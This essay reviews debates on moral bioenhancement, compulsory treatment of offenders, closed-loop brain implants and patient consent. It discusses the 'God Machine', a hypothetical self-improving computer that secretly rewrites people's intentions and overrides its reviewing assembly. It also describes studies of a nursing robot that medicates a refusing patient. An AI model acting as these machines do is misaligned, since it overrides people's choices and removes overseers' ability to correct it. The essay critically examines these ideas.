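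Their most persistent critic, the University of Manchester philosopher John Harris, quotes their 2008 conclusion that "safe, effective moral enhancement would be compulsory" in *Moral Blindness* (2016). An example with invented figures shows why they thought so. Suppose that one in ten million of the world's five billion adults would release an engineered strain of smallpox if they could. Those 500 people would probably be the last to ask for voluntary enhancement. If enhancement were compulsory and worked on 99 per cent of them, five would still be dangerous. The argument therefore needs a treatment that nobody can refuse and that almost never fails.

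Nothing like the God Machine exists. Savulescu and Persson describe an experiment with oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding. One player gave money to another, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. Players who had inhaled oxytocin gave more than those who had inhaled a placebo. But in a later experiment, people on oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several others if that person belonged to a different ethnic group from their own. Savulescu and Persson accept that oxytocin alone would not cure racism or terrorism. In 2020 Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the money experiment with several hundred people and found no overall effect on trust. Even if oxytocin reliably increased trust, it might not make people morally better, since trusting a swindler is not a virtue.

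### The freedom to fall

John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, replied that the only reliable ways to improve people morally were upbringing, education and treatments that sharpen thinking in general. In John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris's main worry was that without this freedom to fall, doing right is no longer a choice, and virtue disappears. Burgess's prison chaplain says much the same about Alex.

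Savulescu and Persson answered that a person who is too kind to be cruel is no less free than one who sometimes gives in to cruelty. They imagine an Oxford mathematics professor who hurries past a beggar outside his college every day. After he starts taking a drug that makes him more aware of other people's suffering, he gives her an apple, but no money because he thinks she would spend it badly. The drug has changed what he notices, but he still acts for his own reasons.

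This is a good answer as long as the professor chose to take the drug. If a colleague had put it in his coffee, the professor would still have his reasons for giving the apple, but someone else would have decided what sort of man he would become.

John Harris later objected mainly to treatments that change people's attitudes without going through their reasoning. Diéguez and Véliz, in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, reply by citing an experiment on 60 Dutch students. A weak electric current through the front of the brain reduced the students' automatic bias against Moroccan names. Nobody had given them an argument, yet they seemed to gain control over a reaction that many of them would not have wanted. One small study of a temporary effect cannot show that the students would treat Moroccans better, but it suggests that a treatment can bypass reasoning and still give a person more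 self-control.

### A device that never has to act

Savulescu and Persson based a second answer on an example by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Many philosophers had assumed that a person is responsible for an act only if he could have done something else. In 1969 Frankfurt described a man, Jones, who decides to shoot another man, Smith. A third man, Black, also wants Smith dead and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones into shooting if he hesitates. Jones shoots Smith without hesitating, for his own reasons. He could not have avoided shooting Smith, but he still seems fully to blame, because Black did nothing.

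In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) imagine a woman with a "freaky mechanism" in her brain that would make her decide to do the right thing if she were about to decide to do wrong. She decides to do right without its help. They argue that she deserves as much praise as anyone else because the mechanism played no part in her decision, so a person can be good without being free to do wrong.

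John Harris compared a person under the God Machine to someone in a room who doesn't know that the door is locked. Persson and Savulescu replied that if the person in the room wants to stay and never tries the door, they stay freely. Harris then gave examples of freedoms that people lose without noticing. If officials secretly cancel a man's passport, he has lost his freedom to travel even if he never goes to an airport. If a machine wipes out his knowledge of Italian while he sleeps, he has lost something even if he dies before he next tries to speak it.

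The passport example is convincing, but it does not refute Frankfurt's. A man with a cancelled passport who stays at home because he likes it there is responsible for staying, even though he is not at liberty to leave. Persson and Savulescu are right about responsibility, and John Harris is right about liberty. *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* (Pugh 2017) quotes John Harris making this distinction himself: "The issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty". But John Harris says elsewhere that he does mean responsibility. Pugh suggests that, for John Harris, a responsible person's decisions must make a difference to what happens. The woman's decision makes no difference, since she would have done the right thing whatever she had been about to decide.

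### What the God Machine does

Savulescu and Persson set their story in 2050, five years after scientists completed the Great Moral Project. People's neurons carry added genes that make each cell transmit its activity and respond to outside signals. A worldwide network connects these cells to the God Machine, a self-teaching, self-improving computer. It monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

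The God Machine acts only to prevent great harm or injustice, so it ignores minor lies and infidelities. When someone intends to murder an innocent person and will certainly do so, the machine intervenes and he "changes his mind". By 2050 it rarely has to act, because moral enhancement has made nearly everyone altruistic and fair.

In their 2016 account of the God Machine, Persson and Savulescu give murder, torture and rape as examples of what it prevents, and say that it may also make a person forget the idea of committing the crime. The machine may now intervene just before a person decides to commit the crime, as well as just after. This change matters because someone who has not yet decided might have changed their mind on their own. The machine would take away that chance and leave them with the false belief that they had done so.

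Ingraham and Smith's implant for burglars would have raised many false alarms without anyone finding out. Savulescu and Persson simply assume that the God Machine reads minds correctly, which nobody in their story could easily check either.

Frankfurt's example defends the God Machine only when it does not intervene. A man whose mind the machine has changed did not decide against murder for his own reasons, so he deserves no credit for refraining. He also cannot tell that the machine intervened. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment*, a later critique, argues that people under the machine could not justifiably praise themselves or anyone else for refraining from a terrible crime. Most people never come close to murder and would worry little about this. But someone who had once been violently angry and walked away could never know whether he had controlled himself or the machine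 had stopped him.

### Slavery, mistakes and oversight

John Harris compared living under the God Machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu replied that the machine takes away only a small part of a person's freedom. They compared it to the law, which also forbids murder without making citizens slaves. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a 2014 review of the arguments, quotes their view that any loss "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims" of serious crime.

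The comparison with slavery is exaggerated, since a slave needs his master's permission for almost everything. But Persson and Savulescu admit that the machine goes further than the law, because people can break a law but cannot disobey the machine. They think the crimes it would prevent are terrible enough to justify this. But the machine also removes a safeguard. Disobedience can help change a bad law, as it did when the juries C. S. Lewis admired refused to convict. If one of the God Machine's rules were wrong, nobody could show it by disobeying.

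John Harris also objected that people would no longer learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answered that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion. They quoted Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who tells his brother about parents who tortured their small daughter and asks why anyone should learn about good and evil if it requires such suffering. Their answer seems right, because the parents had no right to make the girl suffer, whatever they might learn from it.

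In his best objection, he asked how anyone could regulate, challenge or even review the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggested that an elected assembly could review it regularly and decide borderline cases. There would be a permanent list of forbidden acts, such as torturing or killing innocent people who have not consented, and another of permitted acts. If members were about to remove an act from either list, the machine would change their minds too. Persson and Savulescu defended this limit on democracy by pointing to Germany in 1933.

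Germany's constitution also puts some principles, including human dignity, beyond the reach of any amendment, but a German politician can still argue publicly that this is a mistake. The God Machine would stop its reviewers from completing such a thought. That might not matter if its makers had written the two lists perfectly, but if they had made a mistake, the assembly could no more correct the machine than Sledge could correct the humanoids.

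The lists would also need interpretation. Persson and Savulescu mention consent, which Robert Sheckley's watchbirds ignored, so the God Machine would presumably leave surgeons alone. But they write in their 2012 article that the machine protects the interests of any sentient being above a certain threshold. A cow is sentient, and a self-improving machine might well decide that slaughter crosses the threshold. John Harris imagines that it might even conclude that beautiful sights lead people into temptation, and arrange for all future children to be born blind. This is less far-fetched for a machine that has to interpret its list than for one that merely follows it.

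### Whom the God Machine protects

In 2016, Persson and Savulescu conceded that the machine takes away people's freedom, and even their ability, to decide to do grave wrongs. They also conceded that it is not moral enhancement, because it does not give anyone better motives. John Harris accused them of contradicting themselves by asking for better motives while praising a machine that controls behaviour. In *Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) replied that these are two separate proposals and that the machine might still be justified, because freedom must be balanced against other values such as well-being.

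They are right that there is no contradiction. But in 2008 they called for a guarantee against mass murder, which stronger motives cannot provide. Of the two proposals, only the God Machine would provide it, and they do not expect anyone to build one in the foreseeable future, if ever.

The defence of the God Machine depends on its protecting other people from harm. Persson and Savulescu argue that a right to autonomy cannot include a right to torture or kill others, and Mill's harm principle would also allow society to stop a murderer. Neither argument applies to a patient who refuses an antibiotic for his own blood poisoning, because his refusal threatens nobody else.

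John Harris blurs this point in another example. Some seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to. He imagines the God Machine secretly replacing the pills with sugar, and calls this just the sort of thing it would do. Under Persson and Savulescu's rules, the machine should not intervene, because a person who takes his own life has not killed anyone without consent. To justify replacing the pills, they would need a separate argument for hard paternalism, which they do not give. Their argument for the God Machine is about preventing murder, so it does not by itself justify compulsory treatment of the sick.

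### The master who never interferes

In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Robert Sparrow (2013) argues that the God Machine takes away people's freedom even when it does nothing. He uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master could stop him from doing anything but never does. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree because he lives at his master's mercy. Sparrow also points out that the same techniques that remove an intention to murder could be used to control people's motives in general.

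Sparrow concludes that the machine removes people's freedom "altogether", which is too strong. A police force could also arrest far more people than it does, and citizens who control it through laws and courts are not its slaves. But his example shows that if an assembly can rewrite the machine's instructions, a majority has power over every mind in the country, and if nobody can rewrite them, nobody can correct a mistake. Permanent lists, with an assembly deciding everything else, would limit both dangers without removing either.

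Sparrow also explains why manipulating someone's brain differs from educating him, even if both leave him with the same character. A teacher mostly uses language, and she must be ready to give reasons for what she teaches. Her pupil may answer with better ones. A drug works whether or not there are good reasons for giving it. This resembles Strawson's distinction between reasoning with people and managing them. Teachers sometimes drill and bribe children, as Sparrow admits in a note, but those children can dispute it when they grow up.

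He has no such objection to people who enhance themselves, though he doubts they need new science to do it. Ulysses, for example, could have got too drunk to reach the helm instead of being tied up with ropes.

Sparrow's most practical criticism is about who would run a programme of moral enhancement. If people are too selfish and short-sighted to be trusted with nuclear weapons, it is strange to trust them with a technology that controls motives. A government would find it easier to make its citizens docile than to make them good. To prevent that abuse, a country would need strong democratic institutions and citizens who respected each other's rights, and Sparrow thinks such a country would probably not need moral enhancement. The programme would therefore be least safe in the places that seem to need it most. But Sparrow is a little too quick to conclude that a well-run country could do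 without it, since such a country can still contain someone willing to release a stolen virus.

### Little Alex

In 2017 the philosopher Michael Hauskeller defended the freedom to do evil more directly. He started from the chaplain's question in *A Clockwork Orange*, whether a man who chooses the bad may in some way be better than one who has the good forced on him. Hauskeller called this the Little Alex problem. He conceded that it is hard to see how a world without evil could be worse than one where people commit it. But he still thought that the bad can sometimes be better than the good, because a person who cannot do wrong no longer does right by choice.

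John Danaher, a legal scholar in Ireland, replied in 2018 that this argument treats freedom as good in itself. He thought it was more likely a catalyst that makes good acts better and bad acts worse. A gift given freely is better than a forced one, but a murder committed freely is worse than one committed under hypnosis. Danaher also denied that moral enhancement has to destroy moral freedom.

Suppose a good deed is worth 10 points and a murder −10, and that acting freely multiplies either value by 1.5. A free murder then scores −15, so preventing it avoids the worst result. On Danaher's view, the freedom to murder adds nothing good to the murder. But good deeds are much more common than murders, so the machine could still do harm if its presence made good deeds less free, lowering each from 15 to 10. Frankfurt's example suggests that an idle machine would not have this effect, while Sparrow's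 suggests that it would.

Danaher seems to have the stronger argument about a single murder. Hauskeller could reply that the value of being a moral agent belongs to a whole person rather than to his individual acts. But that would be an equally strong objection to imprisoning a murderer for life, which also leaves him few chances to choose good over evil.

The God Machine also differs from Brodsky's treatment of Alex. Pugh points out that Ludovico's Technique leaves Alex free to choose violence and only stops him from carrying it out, so Alex knows that something is restraining him and can complain about it. The God Machine changes the choice itself. This is far less painful, but people have nothing to complain about, because each thinks the decision was his own.

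### If prison, why not an injection?

The God Machine acts on people who have not yet done anything. The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas asked what a state may do to people who have already committed crimes. Most writers on the subject had assumed that offenders must consent to medical treatment, and had argued about whether a prisoner's consent could be valid if the alternative was to stay in prison. Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, questions the assumption itself. He limits his argument to injections that courts or parole boards impose because of a crime and in order to rehabilitate the offender. It runs roughly as follows:

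1. A person who commits a serious enough crime becomes liable to imprisonment without his consent.
2. Preventing him from offending again is an important enough purpose to justify this.
3. A safe injection with the same purpose is not so much worse than imprisonment that it requires his consent.
4. So the state may sometimes give him the injection without his consent.

Douglas compares the injection with what he calls minimal incarceration, imprisonment that severely restricts where people go and whom they meet but exposes them to no unusual danger. This is fair to his opponents, because real prisons are often violent and would make an injection look mild.

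The obvious objection to compulsory moral correction is that people have a right to bodily integrity, meaning freedom from interference with their bodies, which an injection breaches and imprisonment does not. Douglas replies that people also have rights to move about and meet others, and that criminals evidently lose some of the protection of these rights. His opponents must show that it takes a worse crime to lose protection against forced injection than against imprisonment.

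Douglas considers two women who have a new strain of Ebola. Jill would have to spend three months in quarantine to protect the public, while Jane would need only an injection that stops her from infecting others. Both refuse. Douglas does not think it is clearly harder to justify injecting Jane than confining Jill. His view fits poorly with English public health law, which allows compulsory isolation but not compulsory treatment. It fits better with mental health law, because many countries require the same degree of danger for compulsory treatment as for detention.

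Douglas then asks whether an injection does more harm than prison. Prison damages careers and relationships, while many drugs have only minor side effects. An assault on the body can be deeply degrading even if it causes no injury, as rape shows, but he doubts that a forced injection usually feels like that. He notes that children and health workers often have vaccinations under pressure without much distress. This is the weakest part of his case, because a nurse who accepts a vaccine to keep her job is not in the position of a prisoner whom guards hold down. The inmates in *Knecht v. Gillman* also seem to have minded their injections.

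He also denies that an injection must show more contempt than prison does for a person's ability to make his own decisions. Guards can treat a prisoner like a dangerous animal by locking him up as well as by drugging him. Prison also affects the mind, since long isolation can cause depression and even hallucinations.

### Does prison leave the mind alone?

Douglas thinks the most promising reply to his argument would appeal to mental integrity, a right against interference with the mind. An injection to rehabilitate an offender is meant to change how he thinks or feels, while an injection to stop the spread of Ebola is not. Douglas answers only that philosophers had not yet worked out what this right covers. It cannot forbid every influence on the mind, because then advertising and sad songs would violate it.

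Despite this difficulty, the right could plausibly protect a person's capacity to judge and challenge what others are doing to him more strongly than it protects the desires he happens to have. Suppose Porter, the man serving six years for assault, believes that his sentence is unjust. In his cell he can go on believing it, write to his lawyer and refuse therapy. A drug that made him calm and compliant might also make him stop caring whether the sentence was just, and so weaken his ability to object to the drug. A drug that only lowered his sexual desire or his craving for heroin would interfere much less with this ability, and might even help him think more clearly.

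Prison can damage this capacity too, especially through solitary confinement, which is a reason to limit a practice many people already regard as cruel. Barn (2016), in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as 'Criminal Rehabilitation'?*, notes that Douglas needs to defend imprisonment as well as the claim that forced treatment doesn't differ from it in any way that matters. Someone who found the two equally intrusive might conclude that states should imprison fewer people. Douglas (2016), in *Nonconsensual Neurocorrectives and Bodily Integrity*, answers Barn and another critic, Elizabeth Shaw, and continues to question whether bodily integrity rules out treating offenders without consent.

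Douglas's conclusion is modest. He does not defend surgery without consent, and he allows that there may be other good reasons to let an offender choose prison instead. His argument depends on the offender's liability for a crime, so it gives doctors no new power over patients who have done nothing wrong. It helps fill a gap that Lewis left by asking which rights a man who deserves punishment has lost, and why.

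### From philosophy to sentencing

By the 2020s some philosophers were asking whether offenders had a right to treatment, rather than whether the state could impose it. *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* (2022) argues that the state owes offenders an offer of brain treatments that could help them stop offending. Offenders could still refuse. The position is attractive if the treatment works, but a parole board that offered it could easily come to expect them to accept.

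Governments also began to recognise something like mental integrity. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Neither measure settles what a court may do to a convicted offender. The God Machine now also appears in writing about artificial intelligence. Pastwa (2025), in *The God Machine*, discusses it as part of a culture in which technology takes over some of the roles of religion.

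Courts can already order cruder treatments. Since 2011 South Korean judges have been able to impose drugs that suppress sexual desire on certain sex offenders for up to fifteen years, whether or not they consent. South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld this power in 2015, but objected that an offender might start treatment many years after the order with no chance to show that he no longer needed it. In 2024 Louisiana allowed judges to order surgical castration for some sexual crimes against children. An offender who refuses can get three to five more years in prison. Under Nozick's definition this penalty is a threat, because it is added to the sentence he would otherwise serve.

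In England, some sex offenders take similar drugs voluntarily. In May 2025 the justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced plans to extend the scheme to twenty prisons and said she was exploring whether to make it compulsory. Douglas's argument could support compulsion only if the drugs reduce offending. A 2015 Cochrane review found only seven small trials, all more than twenty years old, and could not draw firm conclusions. Men who commit sexual violence out of anger or a wish to dominate may also benefit little from a drug that reduces desire.

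## 2013 to 2026: implants that adjust the brain by themselves

While philosophers were arguing about the God Machine, doctors began to prescribe implants that measure activity in a patient's brain and respond to it without anyone approving each response. These closed-loop stimulators treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and researchers have tried them for depression. They can do far less than the God Machine, and patients agree to have them implanted. The harder questions arise later, when a patient wants to change the settings, stop the stimulation, or keep an implant that someone else wants removed.

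### Sense, compare, stimulate

An ordinary deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through wires in the brain at a strength a doctor has set. The United States approved this treatment for Parkinson's symptoms in 1997, according to Spektrum's *Neuroprothesen*. A closed-loop stimulator also records from the brain. It repeatedly measures the strength of a chosen brain rhythm and changes the stimulation if that strength has crossed a threshold. Delgado needed a computer in the next room to do this to a chimpanzee, but the whole system now fits under a patient's skin.

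If P is the strength of the rhythm, θ the threshold and A the full dose of stimulation, one simple version of the rule is:

stimulation = A when P > θ, and A/2 when P ≤ θ

Someone has to choose the threshold θ. A lower one catches more of the events that matter but also produces more false alarms.

In November 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the RNS System, made by the Californian company NeuroPace. It is for adults whose seizures start in one or two places in the brain and continue despite drugs. When the implant detects activity that might become a seizure, it sends a short burst of pulses to that spot. In the main trial, 191 patients received the implant, but doctors at first turned on the stimulation for only about half of them. Seizures fell by 38 per cent in that half and by 17 per cent in the others, who didn't know their stimulation was off.

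The implant may respond hundreds of times a day in someone who has only a few seizures a month, so most of its responses are to activity that would not have become a seizure. Ingraham and Smith's proposed system for detecting when a parolee was about to commit a burglary would have had the same fault. The fault matters much less with the implant, because each burst of stimulation is brief and patients usually don't feel it.

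Approval for Parkinson's disease took longer. *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's* (Hannon, 2026) describes the 20-year development of a stimulator that responds to brain signals much as a pacemaker responds to the heart. The FDA approved an adaptive setting for Medtronic's stimulators on 20 February 2025 (BCI, Decoded, 2026, *Neurotech has a timing problem*). Such devices mostly follow beta waves, a brain rhythm that changes slowly with the patient's symptoms and medication. They can reduce stimulation when the patient's drugs are working well, since too much at those times can cause involuntary movements.

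### Keeping up with a patient's steps

Constant stimulation often does little for walking, and many people with Parkinson's fall. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson’s disease* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), Louie, Balakid and colleagues tried to match the stimulation to each step. Five patients had electrodes deep in the brain and on its surface. The researchers searched each patient's recordings for the brain rhythm that best showed when a leg was swinging, and found that it differed between patients and even between the two sides of one brain. Each device then gave full stimulation while the opposite leg swung forward and half as much during the rest of the stride, switching within half a second.

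In the clinic, three of the five patients took steps of more equal length than under constant stimulation. Three patients then tried the system at home, spending eight to ten days on each setting without knowing which was on. One of the remaining two lived too far away to take part, and the other's disease had progressed until he needed a wheelchair.

With the step-by-step setting, the odds of reporting fewer falls were about four times as high as with constant stimulation. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 20.22, so the true effect could be very large or almost nothing. All of the improvement came from two patients, because the third did not fall on any setting. One of those two also froze in mid-walk more often, and ratings of stiffness got worse overall. The study shows that an implant can adjust stimulation in time with a person's steps, but it is much too small to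 show that this prevents falls. According to New Atlas' *Brain pacemaker could help Parkinson's patients walk again*, the patients who stayed in the study chose to keep the adaptive stimulation for more than a year afterwards. Their choice deserves some weight because they had tried the alternatives.

### Acting on mood

Deep brain stimulation has a weaker record in depression. In a 90-patient trial published in 2017, 20 per cent of those receiving constant stimulation had improved substantially after six months, compared with 17 per cent of those whose stimulators were off.

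One possible reason is that depression differs from one brain to another. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a closed-loop treatment designed for one woman, Sarah. They found a rhythm in her amygdala that was strong when she felt worst, and another place in her brain where stimulation lifted her mood. They programmed an epilepsy implant to stimulate the second place for six seconds whenever it detected the rhythm. Her score on a 60-point depression scale fell from 33 to 14 soon after they turned it on, and later to below 10. Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman’s severe depression* reports that she said it had changed her lens on life. But Sarah knew that the device was on, and one patient's results cannot show how often the method would work.

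Sarah has to judge her stimulator partly by how she feels, which the stimulator itself changes, whereas a man with a tremor can look at his hand to see whether his is helping. Choosing her threshold also means deciding how low she may feel before the implant acts. If her mother died, the same rhythm might well grow stronger, and the implant could not detect that she had a good reason to be sad. She might still want help, or she might want to grieve without it. Only she can decide, so she needs a way to pause the device.

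The difficulty is greater when treatment is meant to change what a patient wants. Hannah Maslen, an Oxford ethicist quoted in Spektrum, imagines an anorexic patient who says that being thin matters to her more than anything. If stimulation changes her attitude, her doctors need to know that she really wanted this change. Her thanks afterwards would be weak evidence, as Sledge's were, so it would be better to ask her beforehand whether she wants to care less about being thin, as many people with anorexia do.

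### One consent or thousands?

Researchers take great care in obtaining a patient's initial consent. MIT Technology Review's *The tricky ethics of brain implants and informed consent* describes how Nick Ramsey's team in Utrecht recruits people who can barely communicate. The team explains the research more than once, then asks 20 yes-or-no questions to check that the person understands. A legal guardian and an independent observer attend, and the team films everything. This takes about four hours, and the patient then has several weeks to think. Even so, some patients may agree because they feel they ought to be less of a burden on their families.

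Patients consent to a rule that the device then applies, because nobody could ask their permission for each burst of stimulation. The walking device changes its output twice in every stride, and an epileptic patient's seizure would start before the patient could answer.

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, offers a reason to accept this. He distinguishes operational, strategic and moral autonomy, and argues that people can leave lower-level decisions to a device without endangering their moral autonomy. Similarly, a driver with an automatic gearbox leaves the gears to the car but still decides where to go. This argument works well for walking but less well for an implant that acts on mood, because a person's mood affects what she wants.

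A patient's consent also covers only the rule they agreed to. The doctors in the walking study adjusted each device by hand, and a patient could ask them what they had changed. Doris Wang, the neurosurgeon who led the study, told New Atlas that future devices will need to find and adapt to each person's brain signals with very little help from doctors. That would make the treatment available to many more people, but a device that revised its own rule could do something its owner had never agreed to, as Sheckley's watchbirds did. The patient should at least agree in advance how far the settings may move, and be told when the settings reach that limit.

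### Who holds the off switch?

A patient who dislikes a pill can stop taking it. In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) point out that patients with a brain stimulator depend largely on their doctor for its settings. They conclude that doctor and patient need to communicate better than they would over a prescription.

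Patients do have some control. Someone with the epilepsy implant can suspend stimulation by holding a magnet over it. Many people with Parkinson's have a remote control that lets them adjust the strength within limits set by their doctor. In *Making DBS Respond to Everyday Movement*, an episode of the podcast Stimulating Brains, the engineer Eduardo Moraud describes a patient who turned his stimulation up by hand because he found that he walked better. Moraud's team has tested a system that makes such changes automatically when a person starts walking. It would save this man some trouble, but if it replaced his remote control, he would lose the means to work out for himself what suits him.

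Patients should also have a say in choosing the threshold. Stronger stimulation can reduce tremor but also slur speech, and a teacher might prefer a shaky hand to a slurred voice. A doctor can explain what each setting is likely to do, but can't tell the teacher which problem is worse for them.

Dafna Feinholz of UNESCO says in *Mind over machine* (Lennon, 2025) that people need to know they can stop using such tools if they wish. But stopping may be hard. A man who turns off his Parkinson's stimulator may soon be unable to get out of bed, and removing it means another operation. Nobody is coercing him to continue, but his freedom to withdraw is more useful if his doctors will help him change to another treatment.

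Some patients may also lose the wish to stop the stimulation. Spektrum describes a man who became addicted to gambling during brain stimulation and lost his family's savings. He could not see that his behaviour was a problem until the stimulation was off. Even if he had carried an off switch, he might have seen no reason to use it.

### The man who had to choose between two states

Albert Leentjens, a psychiatrist in Maastricht, had met an extreme form of this problem years earlier. His 2004 paper with Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, *Manipulation of mental competence*, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who became manic three years after doctors began stimulating his brain. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help, and his doctors judged that he lacked capacity.

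When they adjusted the stimulator, his mood and judgment returned to normal, but his Parkinson's symptoms got so bad that he could not leave his bed. No setting in between controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. He could live in a nursing home, lucid and severely disabled, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself.

The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, when they considered him competent to decide. He chose stimulation, even though it came with mania. As he wished, he entered a long-stay ward of the regional psychiatric hospital under a legal commitment.

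The treatment had taken away his capacity to consent to it, and his doctors could restore that capacity by changing a setting. They were right to ask him when he could weigh his answer.

His answer still has weaknesses. He gave it while he was helpless in bed, which may have made him willing to accept almost anything in order to move. He was also consenting in advance to a state in which he might object to the locked ward, and unlike Ulysses, he had no set date for his release. To check whether he had changed his mind, the doctors would have to turn the stimulator down and leave him bedridden again, perhaps while he protested. They could have addressed this by asking him, while he was lucid, how often he wanted them to check.

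Philosophers disagree about how to interpret the choice. Richter reports that Kraemer sees it as a matter of authenticity, or being oneself, while Glannon discusses it in terms of autonomy. Richter thinks Kraemer relies too heavily on one patient's testimony. The doctors did not need to settle this, because a competent man may prefer walking to clear thinking for either reason.

Few patients face a choice this stark, but mania is a known risk. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, a 2024 review, lists it among the most common psychiatric disorders after stimulation of the brain area usually chosen for Parkinson's. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old who attacked staff and relatives two days after surgery and tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength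 of the stimulation, and a moderate dose of an antipsychotic controlled it. The Maastricht man's stimulator stayed at the setting his doctors chose, but a closed-loop device could move a patient like him between the two states by itself, so he might gain or lose the ability to consent within an hour.

### Living with a warning

Frederic Gilbert, an ethicist at the University of Tasmania, and colleagues interviewed six of the fifteen Australians who had tested NeuroVista's epilepsy implant about what it was like to live with it (Gilbert, Cook et al., 2017, *Embodiment and Estrangement*). The implant learned the patterns that came before each person's seizures and, instead of stimulating the brain, sent a warning to a hand-held unit so that the wearer could take medicine or get somewhere safe.

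Four of the six patients said the device gave them more confidence or control. One of them started playing cricket. Another ignored the warnings and carried on as usual. Patient 3 had always coped by pretending she didn't have epilepsy, which she found impossible with a unit that was "always beeping and always red". She said it made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became depressed.

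The device only informed Patient 3, and she had volunteered for it. Gilbert and his co-authors suggest that researchers might turn away people who already struggle to see themselves as ill. That could have spared her, but it would also exclude competent adults based on a few interviews. Telling volunteers about her experience and letting them silence the warnings would protect them and leave the decision to them.

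Patient 6 had the opposite experience. The device seemed like an alien at first, then like a teddy bear that stayed beside her at night. In the end, she said, "it became me". She could bake and shower safely, and felt she could do anything. The researchers noted that this confidence might be a distorted view of her abilities.

### Rita Leggett

Patient 6 was very probably Rita Leggett, who took part in the same trial and has a matching history. Doctors diagnosed her with severe epilepsy when she was three. Before she got the implant at 49, she could not go to the supermarket alone, as Gilbert recalls in the Miami Herald. In 2013 her neurologist told her that NeuroVista had run out of money and that the device would have to come out. According to *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* on downes.ca, she had lived happily with it for about three years. She wanted to keep it, but surgeons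 removed it.

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, drew on interviews with one participant over six years. They found that she gained a new ability to act while she had the implant and suffered lasting trauma after losing it. They call this possible evidence that her rights were infringed, and write that the removal "robbed" her of abilities the device had given her.

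Leggett could in principle have refused the operation, but that would not have kept the implant working, because the company that knew how to maintain it was gone. If she gave in for that reason, whether anyone coerced her depends on the baseline, which here is what the trial owed her. If it owed her only a few years of use, ending its support left her no worse off than she was entitled to be. If it owed her continued care, asking to remove the implant because support was ending comes close to a threat.

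Trial doctors usually rely on what the volunteer agreed to at the start. Edward Chang, a neurosurgeon in San Francisco, told MIT Technology Review that his participants know in advance that the implant may come out after some years. Telling them this is honest and prevents false hopes, but Leggett could not have known before the operation what the device would come to mean to her. Although an early agreement to give it back can show that nobody deceived her, it cannot authorise surgery on her years later if she says no.

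Leaving an old implant in place has risks of its own, and a company with no money cannot pay engineers. Cases like Leggett's should be prevented before the first operation, while the sponsor still has funds.

### What the pioneers ask for

Ian Burkhart, who lost the use of his hands in a diving accident at 19, nearly lost an implant in the same way. In 2014 he received one that let him move his hand again. When his research team ran short of money, they told him surgeons would have to take it out and put it back once the funds arrived, according to the French magazine Entrevue. He kept it until 2021, when an infection forced its removal.

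Burkhart co-founded the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group of people who have had brain-computer interfaces, implants that connect the brain to a computer. In November 2026 the coalition published *OUR BCI*, a set of recommendations under 13 headings. It asks researchers to keep devices working for a "reasonable period" after a trial, give people time to prepare for removal, and set aside money for it. It also asks that participants have free access to their own brain data.

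Minfin, a Ukrainian financial news site, adds that the coalition wants trials to settle in advance who will maintain an implant and who will pay. It also wants researchers to consider letting participants keep a device that is helping them. Under its proposals, no confidentiality agreement should stop a participant from talking to a doctor, a lawyer or a regulator. This last rule matters for consent because people like Patient 3 can warn future volunteers only if they are free to speak.

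The recommendations are not binding, and only six members of the coalition worked on this first version, which the group plans to revise every two years. "Reasonable period" is so vague that a sponsor could take it to mean six months. A fund for removal would not have helped Leggett much, because she wanted maintenance, which costs more and has no obvious end. Requiring sponsors to pay for maintenance indefinitely might stop some trials from starting. If sponsors had to fund it for a fixed number of years, and someone other than the company held the money, volunteers would at least know what they were agreeing to, and the money would still be there if the company went bankrupt.

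## 2017 to 2026: how people judge a robot that overrides a patient

A patient with a brain implant has usually agreed to have it, but a nursing robot could act on someone who has just said no. Psychologists can study how people would react to this by writing a short story about such a robot and asking people to judge what it did. The most detailed work of this kind comes from Finland. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, combines interviews in care homes with a series of experiments.

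### Thirty people in care homes

Between October 2017 and June 2018, an anthropologist interviewed 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, of nine homes in southern Finland. Each heard a story in which a robot nurse medicates a patient by force. Most reacted with fear or aversion, mainly because the patient had lost control over his treatment. Many focused so much on this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Those who still managed most daily tasks themselves felt most threatened. A few who needed a great deal of care supposed they would get used to anything. This is worrying because a care home could override these residents most easily.

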